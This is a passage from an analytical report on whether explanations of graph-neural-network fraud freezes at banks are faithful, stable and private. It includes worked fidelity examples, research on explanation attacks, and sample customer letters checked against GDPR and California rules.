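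Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(S alone)

A high Fidelity+ means the model's result depended on the links in the explanation. A Fidelity− near zero means those links are enough to reproduce the result.

One possible explanation of A's freeze is her links to B and C. Without them, A is linked only to the cleared accounts D and E, and her score falls from 0.679 to 0.095. With only the links to B and C, all her neighbours are confirmed fraudsters, and her score rises to 0.977. The table compares this explanation with a shorter and a longer one. As before, an account without links gets an average flag of 0.

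| Links in the explanation | Score without them | Fidelity+ | Score with only them | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.977 | −0.298 |
| B | 0.438 | 0.241 | 0.977 | −0.298 |
| B, C, D and E | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.679 | 0 |

Fidelity+ shows that B alone is an incomplete explanation, but Fidelity− does not. Listing all four links does not lower either score, even though A could not tell from that list which links counted against her. Fidelity scores are therefore useful only for comparing explanations of similar size.

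The negative values are also a problem when a lower Fidelity− is treated as a sign of a more faithful explanation, as in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025). Taken literally, this rule ranks −0.298 above 0, so an explanation scores better for leaving out D and E, the evidence in A's favour. *GInX-Eval* (2023) avoids this by using the absolute value of the gap, which makes 0 the best possible score.

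Keeping or dropping the minus sign on Fidelity− also affects the characterization score, a common way to combine the two measures by taking the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. With equal weights, the links to B and C score 0.81 if the researcher keeps the minus sign and 0.64 if the researcher drops it.

Papers also differ on which measure they call Fidelity+ and which they call Fidelity−. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two names, and its formulas count how often the decision changes, not how far the score moves. By that count, the links to B and C are a perfect explanation, because A's account unfreezes without them and stays frozen with only them. If a vendor tells a bank that its explanations have "90% fidelity", the bank should ask for the formula.

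### Testing a model on graphs it has never seen

In the toy model, the score rose from 0.679 to 0.977 because the test removed D and E, which had been holding it down. With a real GNN, the rise could also have a second cause. Accounts that share devices with other people usually have some honest neighbours, so the training data may contain few or no accounts whose neighbours are all confirmed fraudsters. The model's score for such a graph may therefore mean little, as with LIME's altered copies.

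If the score rose, a bank could not tell whether the test had removed evidence in the customer's favour or had produced a graph unlike those the model was trained on. Fidelity+ has the same weakness. If the score falls sharply when the explanation is removed, the model may have relied on those links, or the remaining graph may be unlike its training data. In the second case, the test would make a poor explanation look faithful.

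*GInX-Eval* gives a reason to distrust fidelity scores, which is that they are computed on altered graphs that differ from the training data. It adds that the risk is greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete. A tester can dim a pixel in a photograph slightly, but a shared device is either in the graph or not. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes a broader family of fidelity measures that are more reliable when the altered graphs differ from the training data. An early version of *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* cites research in which widely used fidelity measures deviated by about 30% from their correct values. With errors that large, a small difference in fidelity scores is weak evidence that one explanation method is more faithful than another.

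A bank can reduce the uncertainty for its own model by searching its training data for accounts with neighbourhoods like the cut-down ones, and disregarding the test if it finds none.

### Why fraud data seldom has a right answer

Researchers rarely know the right explanation for a fraud decision, so they usually cannot check a model's explanation against it and have to test the explanation by altering the graph. An investigation may establish that a payment was fraudulent, but not which links made the model flag it. Often, even whether the payment was fraudulent is unknown. Komarov (2026), in *Graph—Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control*, describes confirmed fraud labels as rare, delayed and biased towards methods that investigators already know.

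Even a complete account of a crime can fail to explain why a model flagged it. A model can flag a money launderer because of an odd currency, without using the ring of accounts that the launderer belongs to. Citing the ring would then misstate the reason for the decision, even though the ring explains the crime. Nerini and colleagues therefore reject tests that compare explanations with planted patterns. They argue that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour, even if the model has learned something other than what its developers intended.

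Most research on explainable fraud detection has not tested its explanations. Zafar and Wu's systematic review of 49 articles, *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection* (*Artificial Intelligence Review*, 2026), found that more than 80% used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. But accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate explanations. The bank's model could be right about every account, and LIME would still attribute the freeze to A's own activity if an analyst ran it only on her data.

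Zafar and Wu also found a flaw in how the data is prepared. Because fraud is rare, developers often rebalance the data, for example by adding artificial fraud cases with a technique called SMOTE. If they do this before they set aside the test data, the artificial cases can end up in the background sample that SHAP uses as its baseline. SHAP then compares each customer with a population that has a far higher fraud rate than the bank's, so the main reasons listed for a customer's score may change even though the score does not.

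There is no common test that would expose such errors. Jain and colleagues found no standard benchmark for explanations in financial fraud detection and called for public datasets and agreed measures.

### Tests against known criminals

Shahbazi and colleagues used simulated payments with planted laundering rings, so the transactions in each ring were known. They ran GNNExplainer on five illicit transactions for each type of ring and compared its top links with the other transactions in the ring. They measured overlap as the number of links in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They repeated the test with randomly chosen links and with the model's attention weights, which this type of GNN gives to neighbours when it averages their data.

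For their best model, the average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for random links. If a ring has ten links and the method names ten, an overlap of 21.4% means that three or four are correct. GNNExplainer clearly found something, but an investigator would see only about a third of the ring, mixed with a larger number of unrelated payments. The results varied widely by type of ring:

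| Type of ring | Share of the ring within reach | Overlap, GNNExplainer | Overlap, attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (no fixed shape) | 53.7% | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Fan-in (many accounts pay one) | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Scatter-gather (money splits, then reunites) | 100% | 19.7% | 1.2% |
| Cycle (money returns to its source) | 88.0% | 18.3% | 1.9% |
| Fan-out (one account pays many) | 100% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
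| Gather-scatter (one account collects, then pays out) | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Stack (money passes through layers of accounts) | 24.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Shahbazi and colleagues attribute the 4.1% for stacks mainly to the limited reach of the neighbourhood they sampled, which contained only about a quarter of the ring on average. A GNN cannot use links outside its neighbourhood, so no faithful explanation could name them. An investigator who relies on the explanation will therefore miss most of such a ring.

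Limited reach probably doesn't fully explain the low overlap, though. The researchers say they scored each explanation only against the links within reach, so the missing three quarters should not have lowered its score. Random rings had the highest overlap even though only about half of their links were within reach. Gather-scatter rings were entirely within reach, yet GNNExplainer's overlap on them was 8.1%, lower than that of the attention weights. The researchers left out an eighth type, the bipartite ring, which had no links within reach. Counting it as zero would have lowered the average to 18.7%.

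The researchers call their measure faithfulness, but it compares explanations with the crime, not with the model. A low overlap can mean that GNNExplainer misidentified what the model relied on, or that it identified this correctly and the model relied on something else. Their results suggest that the model matters a great deal. With the same explanation method, the average overlap across ring types was about 11.5% for their smallest GNN, 14.0% for a larger one and 21.4% for the best. These figures are rough because each average covers only 35 transactions.

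Komarov compared GNNExplainer's explanations with investigators' judgement. He built a fraud detector for payments between companies and tested it on 1.1 million transfers among 240,000 accounts, with 42 synthetic fraud rings that a financial-crime investigator had verified. For 120 flagged accounts, investigators had marked the counterparties that mattered. The links that GNNExplainer ranked highest recovered those counterparties at what Komarov calls 87% fidelity.

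This test of plausibility shows that the explanations point to the people an investigator would look at, which is useful to a fraud team, but not that the model flagged the accounts because of those people. Komarov's detector has one branch that processes the graph and another that processes each account's payments in order. Without the graph branch, it still reached an AUC of about 97%, against 99.0% for the full model, so it could often have flagged an account without using the account's counterparties. Komarov also doesn't report how often counterparties chosen at random would match the ones investigators marked. If a flagged account had only five counterparties and the investigators had marked four, a random choice would also do well.

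The 87% and 21.4% figures measure different things, so they do not show that Komarov's explanations are four times as good. One measures agreement with investigators about individual accounts, and the other measures overlap with entire planted rings.

### Tests against the model

Nerini and colleagues compared explanations with the model's own behaviour. Their scores, described earlier, measure how often removing items in an explanation's order changed the output faster than removing them in random order, so guessing would score about 0.5. The comparison also reduces the problem of unfamiliar graphs, because removing items in random order produces them too.

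The table gives their results for classifying nodes, the task closest to scoring an account. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by how sharply the output responds to it. Deconvolution traces the output backwards through the network, and GraphMask learns which links the model does not need. The last column shows how similar a method's results were when the researchers ran it twice on the same case.

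| Method | Ranking of features | Ranking of links | Similarity of repeated runs (links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend a score of at least 0.6 before a firm relies on a method. GNNExplainer, which Shahbazi, Komarov and Dao all used to explain fraud decisions, passes for features but fails for links. Its true result may be somewhat better, because the test counts a tie with the random order as a failure. Nerini and colleagues excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which did not meet their selection criteria, and none of their data involved fraud. They advise firms to repeat the test on their own data with at least 100 cases, and with 200 to 500 before using a method in production.

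They recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it is fast and scored well throughout. But it has the same weakness as SubgraphX with fraud flags. A cleared account has a flag of 0, and the method multiplies each input by its gradient, so the flags on D and E would get no weight.

They also measured how many changes it took to flip the model's decision. The average was 37 removals for the best ranking of links and 43 for GNNExplainer's. The decision to freeze in A's case flips after one removal. If a fraud model's decisions depended on dozens of links, an explanation short enough to read would have to leave most of them out.

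The revised version of *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* measures how much a short explanation leaves out. Its author, Uddin, trained four types of model on the same card transactions, each with 445 input columns, and explained 2,000 of their decisions. He then replaced the ten most important columns with values from random training transactions and measured how much of the prediction disappeared. For fraud cases, 56% disappeared with XGBoost and 36% with the GNN. Replacing ten random columns removed only about 2%, so the explanations had identified columns that mattered. But a list of ten reasons would still omit almost two thirds of what moved the GNN's score.

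Uddin's test covers only a transaction's own columns and holds its neighbours' data fixed, so it does not measure what the links contributed. This may matter little here, because an otherwise identical network without links detected fraud at least as well. For account A, however, leaving out the links would remove nearly the whole explanation.

As described earlier, Sun and colleagues found that GNNExplainer picks out the right links more reliably if the model keeps the direction of each link. PGExplainer improved by a similar amount on the same artificial graph. Its AUC, which measures how well a method ranks the known links above the others, rose from 0.778 to 0.905. The difference was negligible on a standard graph where direction did not matter.

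The real graphs had no known correct explanations, so the paper reports fidelity scores for them. On a network of scientific papers, GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ rose from 0.673 to 0.824 and its Fidelity− fell from 0.853 to 0.329. PGExplainer's Fidelity− got worse on two graphs of Amazon products. Fraud appears in the paper only as a motivating example. The paper's formulas for the two scores differ from the usual ones and do not fit all of its results, so its figures are hard to compare with those in other papers.

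Sun and colleagues trained a new model for each way of preparing the graph, so their gains do not come from better explanations of the same model. If a bank's model does not use the direction of payments, a faithful explanation has to leave it out too. An analyst who later adds arrows to the picture makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful, because the arrows show information the model did not use.

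### Whether the explanation stays the same

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes each time the bank produces it. Nerini and colleagues found that methods based on the model's internal calculations gave identical results on repeated runs. The results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask, which start from random values, varied between runs.

GNNExplainer's 0.96 is less reassuring than it looks because the scale is generous. The researchers treat each explanation as a vector of weights, scale both vectors to length 1 and subtract half the distance between them from 1. If one run selected only B and the next selected only C, the pair would score 0.29, not 0. An average of 0.96 is therefore possible even if one pair in 20 has no links in common, provided all the other pairs are identical. Nerini and colleagues advise running such methods several times. A bank that explains a single freeze should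 also look at the result of each run, since an average over many customers doesn't show how consistent the explanation is for this one.

Consistency is not evidence of faithfulness either. Deconvolution gave the same answer every time, but its ranking of features was little better than chance. When a method's explanation changes, neither version is necessarily wrong. A would have kept her account if either her link to B or her link to C had been absent, so a method could name one link on Monday and the other on Tuesday and be right both times.

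Small changes to the graph can affect explanations much more than repeated runs do. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) reports that an attacker who changed two links in the graph could alter 70% of the links in an explanation, while the model's prediction stayed correct. The attacker needed only limited knowledge of the explanation method. The same kind of attack also altered half of the links chosen by a method that, like LIME, fits a simpler model.

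*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) also looked for small changes that leave the prediction unchanged. Its attacks relied on full access to the model and were designed for PGExplainer, but they worked against GNNExplainer and SubgraphX too.

These results are worst cases, because the attackers searched for the most damaging links. The experiments do not show how often an ordinary event, such as a customer buying a second-hand phone, would change an explanation as much. But a fraud ring controls many of its own links. If it learned enough about the bank's system, it could add a few links that left its accounts frozen but made the explanation point to an honest customer.

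*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) has since proposed explanations that come with a guarantee. The method divides a graph into parts, explains each part separately and combines the results by vote. An attacker who changes a limited number of links can affect only some of the votes, so the final explanation provably stays close to the original. The method does not yet work for scoring a single node, because that node would have to be in every part and the parts share no nodes. A bank therefore cannot use it to explain why it froze A's account. The 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still warns that explanations can vary when the input or method changes slightly.

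Uddin found that the GNN's explanations were robust to noise but less stable when the model was retrained. When he added 1% random noise to the numerical columns, the GNN's ten most important columns hardly changed, while about two of XGBoost's ten did. But when he trained each of the four models three times from different random starting points, the GNN's ranking of its most important columns was the least consistent. Its agreement score was 0.826, where 1 means identical rankings, against 0.907 for XGBoost.

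Banks retrain fraud models regularly, so the model in use when a customer asks for an explanation may not be the one that froze her account. Even if both models would have frozen it, the reasons may differ. To explain the procedure it actually applied, the bank has to keep the old model and the graph as it stood on the day of the decision.

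## From a model explanation to a lawful notice

An explanation method gives the bank a list of weights on links and features, and the bank has to turn that list into a letter. The three drafts below are addressed to the owner of account A and assume that the bank has not reported her for suspected money laundering, because a report would limit what it could tell her. For the comparison with California, they also assume that A is a sole trader's business account, because the CCPA exempts nearly all personal accounts.

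### Three letters about one freeze

The vague letter:

> We have restricted your account after a routine security check. We use a range of tools, including automated ones, to protect our customers from fraud. For security reasons we cannot give you further details.

The data dump:

> The fraud score is 0.679, above the threshold of 0.5. It is calculated as sigmoid(−2.5 + 0.5a + 6m), with a = 0.5 and m = 0.5. The account is linked by shared device to accounts B and C, each with a flag of 1 and a contribution of +0.435, and to accounts D and E, each with a flag of 0 and a contribution of −0.143.

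The specific letter:

> On 3 March our fraud-detection software froze your account. No employee reviewed the decision first. The main reason was that four other accounts have used the same devices as you. We found fraud on two of them, which raised your fraud score, and cleared the other two, which lowered it. If we had found fraud on only one, we would not have frozen your account. Your own payments had very little effect. The two accounts with fraud findings used an Android phone on which you last logged in on 14 January. We have not concluded that you took part in any fraud. Until we finish our review, you cannot withdraw money or make payments such as rent. We will not use this score for any other decision. If you sold, lent or lost this phone, bought it second-hand or do not recognise it, please tell us. An investigator who can unfreeze your account will read your answer. You can also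 ask for a copy of your data, correct mistakes and complain to the privacy regulator. We are not allowed to treat you worse for doing so. We have left out the other customers' names and the details of our calculation.

The table checks the letters against the six GDPR tests and the four items that section 7222(b) of the California regulations requires.

| Requirement | Vague letter | Data dump | Specific letter |
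|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: specific to this decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR: true | Misleading, since nobody checked | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR: data used and their influence | No | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR: intelligible | Yes, but almost empty | No | Yes |
| GDPR: usable | No | Barely | Yes |
| GDPR: consequences | Partly | No | Yes |
| California: specific purpose | No | No | Yes |
| California: logic, in plain language | No | No | Yes |
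| California: outcome and use of the score | No | Partly | Yes |
| California: other rights and ban on retaliation | No | No | Yes, with links |

The data dump fails despite containing the most information, because the CJEU held that a complex formula is not an explanation. It also reveals information about four other customers. The specific letter omits the score, the threshold and the weights, which A does not need and a fraud ring could use.

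The notice mentions rent because EU guidelines, cited by the Court of Justice, recommend "real, tangible examples" of the consequences. The promise not to reuse the score matters in California, where a business must also explain any plan to base another significant decision on the same output. The California Privacy Protection Agency also requires any link about the customer's other rights to lead to the relevant section of the privacy policy, not to its first page.

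The truth test is the hardest for the specific letter to pass. The toy model has only two weights, so the bank can truthfully write that A's payments had very little effect. With a real GNN, the bank would need an explanation method that it had tested on its own model.

### When the reason is in somebody else's record

The specific letter does not name B, but if A lent her phone only to B, her brother, she can tell from the letter that the bank found fraud on his account. If the letter left out the phone and the date, she could not answer the accusation, so a data protection authority or a court may have to decide how much she sees.

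The bank can sometimes avoid the conflict by questioning the customer before it explains its decision. An investigator could ask A which phones she has used since November and who else used them. If her answer explains the link, the bank can unfreeze the account without revealing anything about B. This helps an honest customer quickly, but she is still entitled to the explanation if she wants it.

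An explanation that lists links reveals part of the graph directly, but one that mentions only a person's own features can also reveal links. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (Olatunji and Funke, 2022) tests an attacker who has a feature explanation for every node but cannot see the links. The attacker compares the explanations in pairs and guesses that nodes with the most similar explanations are linked. This works because linked nodes tend to get similar labels for similar reasons.

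On a network of scientific papers, the attack reached an AUC of 0.98, against 0.80 for comparing the papers' features without any explanations. On the network most similar to a bank's, which linked 3,783 Bitcoin traders who had rated each other's trustworthiness, the attack reached only 0.68, partly because each trader had just eight features.

These figures are for explanations based on the model's gradients, including Input×Gradient, which Nerini and colleagues recommend as the default. Explanations from GNNExplainer leaked almost nothing by themselves, mainly because they gave nearly every feature the same weight. A bank that chose GNNExplainer for privacy would therefore get uninformative explanations.

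Exact explanations may help an attacker recover links between people even when noise is added to the rest of the data. *ReconXF* (Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra, 2025) studied an attacker who sees exact explanations but only noisy versions of people's features and labels. The noise came from differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about one person from published data. The attack first filtered out some of the noise, and it recovered links better than earlier attacks did.

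Olatunji and Funke propose changing parts of each explanation at random, which made their attack no better than guessing, with only a small loss of quality. A bank could hardly use this defence in letters to customers, because some customers would receive false reasons.

For a bank that sends individual letters, the wider leak is a smaller problem than the brother's fraud record, because an attacker needs explanations for many accounts and a letter with one main reason contains far less information than a full list of weights. The risk grows if the bank offers detailed explanations through a self-service portal, which California allows, and a fraud ring or a claims company pools them.

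### Keeping the graph as it was

A can ask for an explanation months after the freeze, and by then the graph will have changed. Suppose the bank clears B in April and A writes in May. The model then gives her a score of 0.321 on the May graph, and the bank finds no reason for the freeze. The link may also be gone if the model uses only the past 120 days of data, as Capital One's did.

To explain the March decision, the bank therefore needs a snapshot from March, which would include:

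- the account's own data and its links, with their dates and types;
- the neighbours' data, including fraud findings as the bank knew them that day;
- the version of the model and the threshold;
- the version and settings of the explanation method.

If each account has ten links, two hops cover about 110 other accounts, so a snapshot of one frozen account is small. Snapshots of every account at every scoring would take up far more space, and the bank has less reason to keep them, although California's access right also covers decisions in the customer's favour.

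Another option, which needs less storage, is to produce the explanation at the time of the freeze and keep only that. In the tests by Nerini and colleagues, Input×Gradient took about 0.01 seconds to explain one node's classification and GNNExplainer took 0.87 seconds. At those speeds, explaining a million scores would take one machine about three hours with Input×Gradient and ten days with GNNExplainer. But nobody could later check a stored explanation against the data, so it would be weak evidence if A complained to the authority.

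Snapshots also create a privacy problem, because each one holds other customers' data. The GDPR does not allow a controller to keep personal data longer than it needs them, so the bank must set a deletion date and justify it, for example by citing the time limits for complaints. A bank that buys its fraud scores from a vendor has to write these duties into the contract, since only the vendor has the graph.

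The letter must also distinguish the reason for the March decision from what the bank believes now. If the bank has cleared B since the freeze, the March reason still correctly explains the March decision, but the bank should say that the reason no longer holds and unfreeze the account.

### When the model samples neighbours at random

Some accounts have thousands of links, so many GNNs average over a random sample of neighbours to save time. Suppose the toy model drew two of A's four neighbours each time it scored her:

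| Neighbours drawn | Chance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 in 6 | 0.977 | Frozen |
| One of B and C, one of D and E | 4 in 6 | 0.679 | Frozen |
| D and E | 1 in 6 | 0.095 | Not frozen |

The same account, with the same data, would not be frozen one time in six. If the bank reran the model to answer her request, the new score might contradict its original decision. If the model originally sampled B and C, a faithful explanation would be that every neighbour it sampled had committed fraud, but this would misrepresent her links.

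Storing the sample makes the score reproducible, but the decision remains just as arbitrary. A fixed sampling rule is better for explanations. Capital One's model kept only the most recent earlier sessions for each shared device, so the same graph always produced the same sample. Averaging over many samples also helps. A's average score over all six draws is 0.631, and the freeze no longer depends on which sample is drawn.

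### Choosing the convenient explanation

Because removing either B's link or C's would have prevented the freeze, a bank with weak evidence against B can name only C in its letter without saying anything false.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts debugging a model, where everyone involved wants the most accurate explanation, with explaining a bank's refusal to a customer, who may use the explanation to challenge it. The bank therefore has an incentive to choose an explanation that she cannot contest. The paper argues that the bank can nearly always find one, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.

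Their experiments on ordinary tables of data show how much room there is:

- Four explanation methods, applied to the same person and the same model, gave markedly different answers about which features mattered.
- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 different counterfactual explanations existed for each person.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.
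- In a constructed example, changing the group of people with whom SHAP compared a person moved almost all the weight from one feature to another.

A provider can also deceive deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's owner can make both methods produce misleading explanations, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Bordt and colleagues consider ordinary discretion over methods and settings the harder problem. A regulator might find a deliberate trick by reading the code, but it could hardly object to a reasonable choice.

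They also argue that checking the explanations is pointless, because an examiner who can test whether an explanation matches the model must be able to run the model, and can then look directly for unfair decisions. This is persuasive for discrimination, which shows up across many decisions, but less so for A, who wants to know why the bank froze one account and needs an explanation that somebody has checked.

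Even if a decision has no single true reason, an authority that can run the model can tell true explanations from false ones. In A's case, "You would have kept your account without the link to C" is true, and "we froze your account because of your payments" is false. The bank can still choose among true statements, but a rule could narrow that choice, for example by requiring the bank to name every link whose removal would have prevented the freeze. For A, those are the links to B and C. Such a rule would not work for every account, because some decisions change only after dozens of links are removed.

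### Who can check an explanation

Customers cannot do this checking themselves, even if they cooperate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees many people's decisions and explanations but not the model. A LIME-type explanation describes the model only for cases close to the person's own, so the auditor needs other people in the same small region. With many features, these regions are often so small that the auditor would need an impossible amount of data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users, including those organised by campaigners, cannot audit such explanations, and that only an auditor with deeper access to the model could.

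Data protection authorities in Europe can already demand that access. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the personal data and information they need from a controller. For A's freeze, that would include the March snapshot and the model.

Explanations may reduce the work of an auditor who can query the model, although some consider them useless in that case. *XAudit* (2022) found that they significantly reduced the number of queries an auditor needed on average, but not always in the worst case. It left approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, and an auditor of a bank should expect explanations of that kind.

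Cryptography can let a customer check an explanation without the bank revealing its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) has the bank commit in advance to a fixed model and fixed LIME settings. With each explanation, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets the customer verify that the bank ran LIME correctly on that model, without learning anything else about the model. For neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check.

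This stops a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from changing the settings to suit a particular customer. It does not stop the bank from picking convenient settings at the start, and proving that LIME ran correctly does not show that its explanation is good. Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks and random forests on tabular data. With a graph model, a customer would also need assurance that the bank used the right links and the right findings about her neighbours. A proof about the calculation cannot show that the bank was right about B.

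### Alternatives to post-hoc explanation

The most direct alternative is a simple model with a few columns that summarise the graph. The toy model is an example, since the average flag of A's neighbours could be a column in a table, and the bank can read the reason for the freeze from the formula. Alipay's tree model also uses such columns, but explaining its decisions still requires a method such as SHAP.

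It is uncertain how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a formula short enough for a customer to understand. The GNN's lead over XGBoost was modest at Capital One, where XGBoost was given no information about links, so adding columns that summarise the links might close part of the gap. The lead was much larger on simulated money laundering. XGBoost is itself too complex to read, and a short formula would probably do worse. A bank would have to fit such a formula to its own data to find out how much worse.

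Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict. An interpretable model would also leave other problems unsolved, since the reason for the freeze would still be in the records of B and C.

To reduce the cost, a bank could use the simple model for automatic freezes, which need an explanation, and the GNN only to choose further cases for investigators. This fits the Indian study of mule accounts, in which graph models were better only further down the list of alerts. The arrangement works legally only if the investigators really decide those further cases.

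Fixed reason codes do not change the model, so they do not affect how well it detects fraud. The bank writes a list of approved reasons, such as "device shared with accounts on which we found fraud", and software picks those that match the highest weights. The wording is consistent, and lawyers can check it in advance. But a code describes the decision poorly when the model relied on something that is not on the list, and a code without further detail would be the same for A as for a customer whose neighbours had all committed fraud.

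Codes work better with the customer's own facts filled in. The software library that Nerini and colleagues describe has templates for this, and one sample sentence includes the phrase "connections to 3 accounts with prior defaults". Jain and colleagues suggest a counterfactual version, which tells a customer that the bank would have approved the blocked payment if she had made it from her registered phone. Neither group tested its messages on customers. Nerini and colleagues expect their templates to keep an explanation faithful to the weights, but wrong weights would still produce a wrong explanation.

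A current language model could easily turn the subgraph into a letter as clear as the specific one above. But the letter can be no more faithful than the weights and records behind it, and fluent prose makes a wrong reason more convincing. The model might also add a plausible detail, such as a motive, that played no part in the score. The model should therefore receive only the facts the bank may disclose, and the bank should check every statement in the letter against the stored record. With four links and two findings, a template would be enough and carry less risk.

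### What a reviewer needs

Human review can correct the decision as well as explain it, but only if the reviewer can do more than agree with the score. The Uber and Ola rulings in Amsterdam turned on that difference. To judge A's case, an investigator would need:

- the four linked accounts, with the devices, the dates and the outcome of each investigation;
- the evidence behind the findings on B and C, since a mistake there would have caused a mistake here;
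- the direction in which each link moved the score;
- a tool that recalculates the score without a given link or finding;
- A's own answer;
- enough time, and the authority to unfreeze the account.

A subgraph from an explanation method supplies only part of the first item, and the rest comes from the bank's files and the customer. An explanation can also make the review worse. Bordt and colleagues warn that it may create the false impression that a decision was objective. As a safeguard, the investigator can record a provisional view of the evidence before she sees the score.

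The bank can also measure whether its reviewers make a difference. If about 280 of every 1,000 flagged customers are honest, as Curve's figures suggest, reviewers who clear only ten of the 1,000 are missing at least 270 honest customers. A bank that does not know its own error rate can mix old cases with known outcomes into the reviewers' queue and see how many they get right.

### Each duty and the methods that serve it

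| Legal duty | What it needs technically | Do current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain this decision (both laws) | An explanation computed on the graph as it was that day | Yes, if the bank stored a snapshot or the explanation |
| Describe what the system actually did (GDPR) | A method that the bank has tested for faithfulness on its own model | Partly; results for links vary widely between methods |
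| State which data counted and how much (GDPR) | Weights for features and links, with their direction | Partly; a short list can omit most of what moved the score |
| Say what would have changed the result (one way to meet the GDPR duty) | A search for small changes to links and findings | Often, but CF-GNNExplainer sometimes finds no answer |
| Use plain language (both laws) | Templates or a language model, with checks against the record | Yes |
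| Let the person contest the decision (GDPR) | Devices, dates and findings matched to the main reasons | The data exist, but other people's rights may limit disclosure |
| Protect other people's data (both laws) | Letters without names, and limits on bulk access to explanations | Partly; the person may recognise who is meant |
| State the purpose, the outcome and the role of the score (California) | A record of how the business reached the decision | Yes, without any explanation method |
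| Provide a reviewer who can change the result (both laws, unless a Californian business offers an opt-out) | Case files, a recalculation tool, time and authority | No; methods can only support the reviewer |
| Let an authority verify the explanation (GDPR) | The stored graph, the model and its settings | Yes, with full access; Yadav and colleagues have not tested their proofs on graph models |
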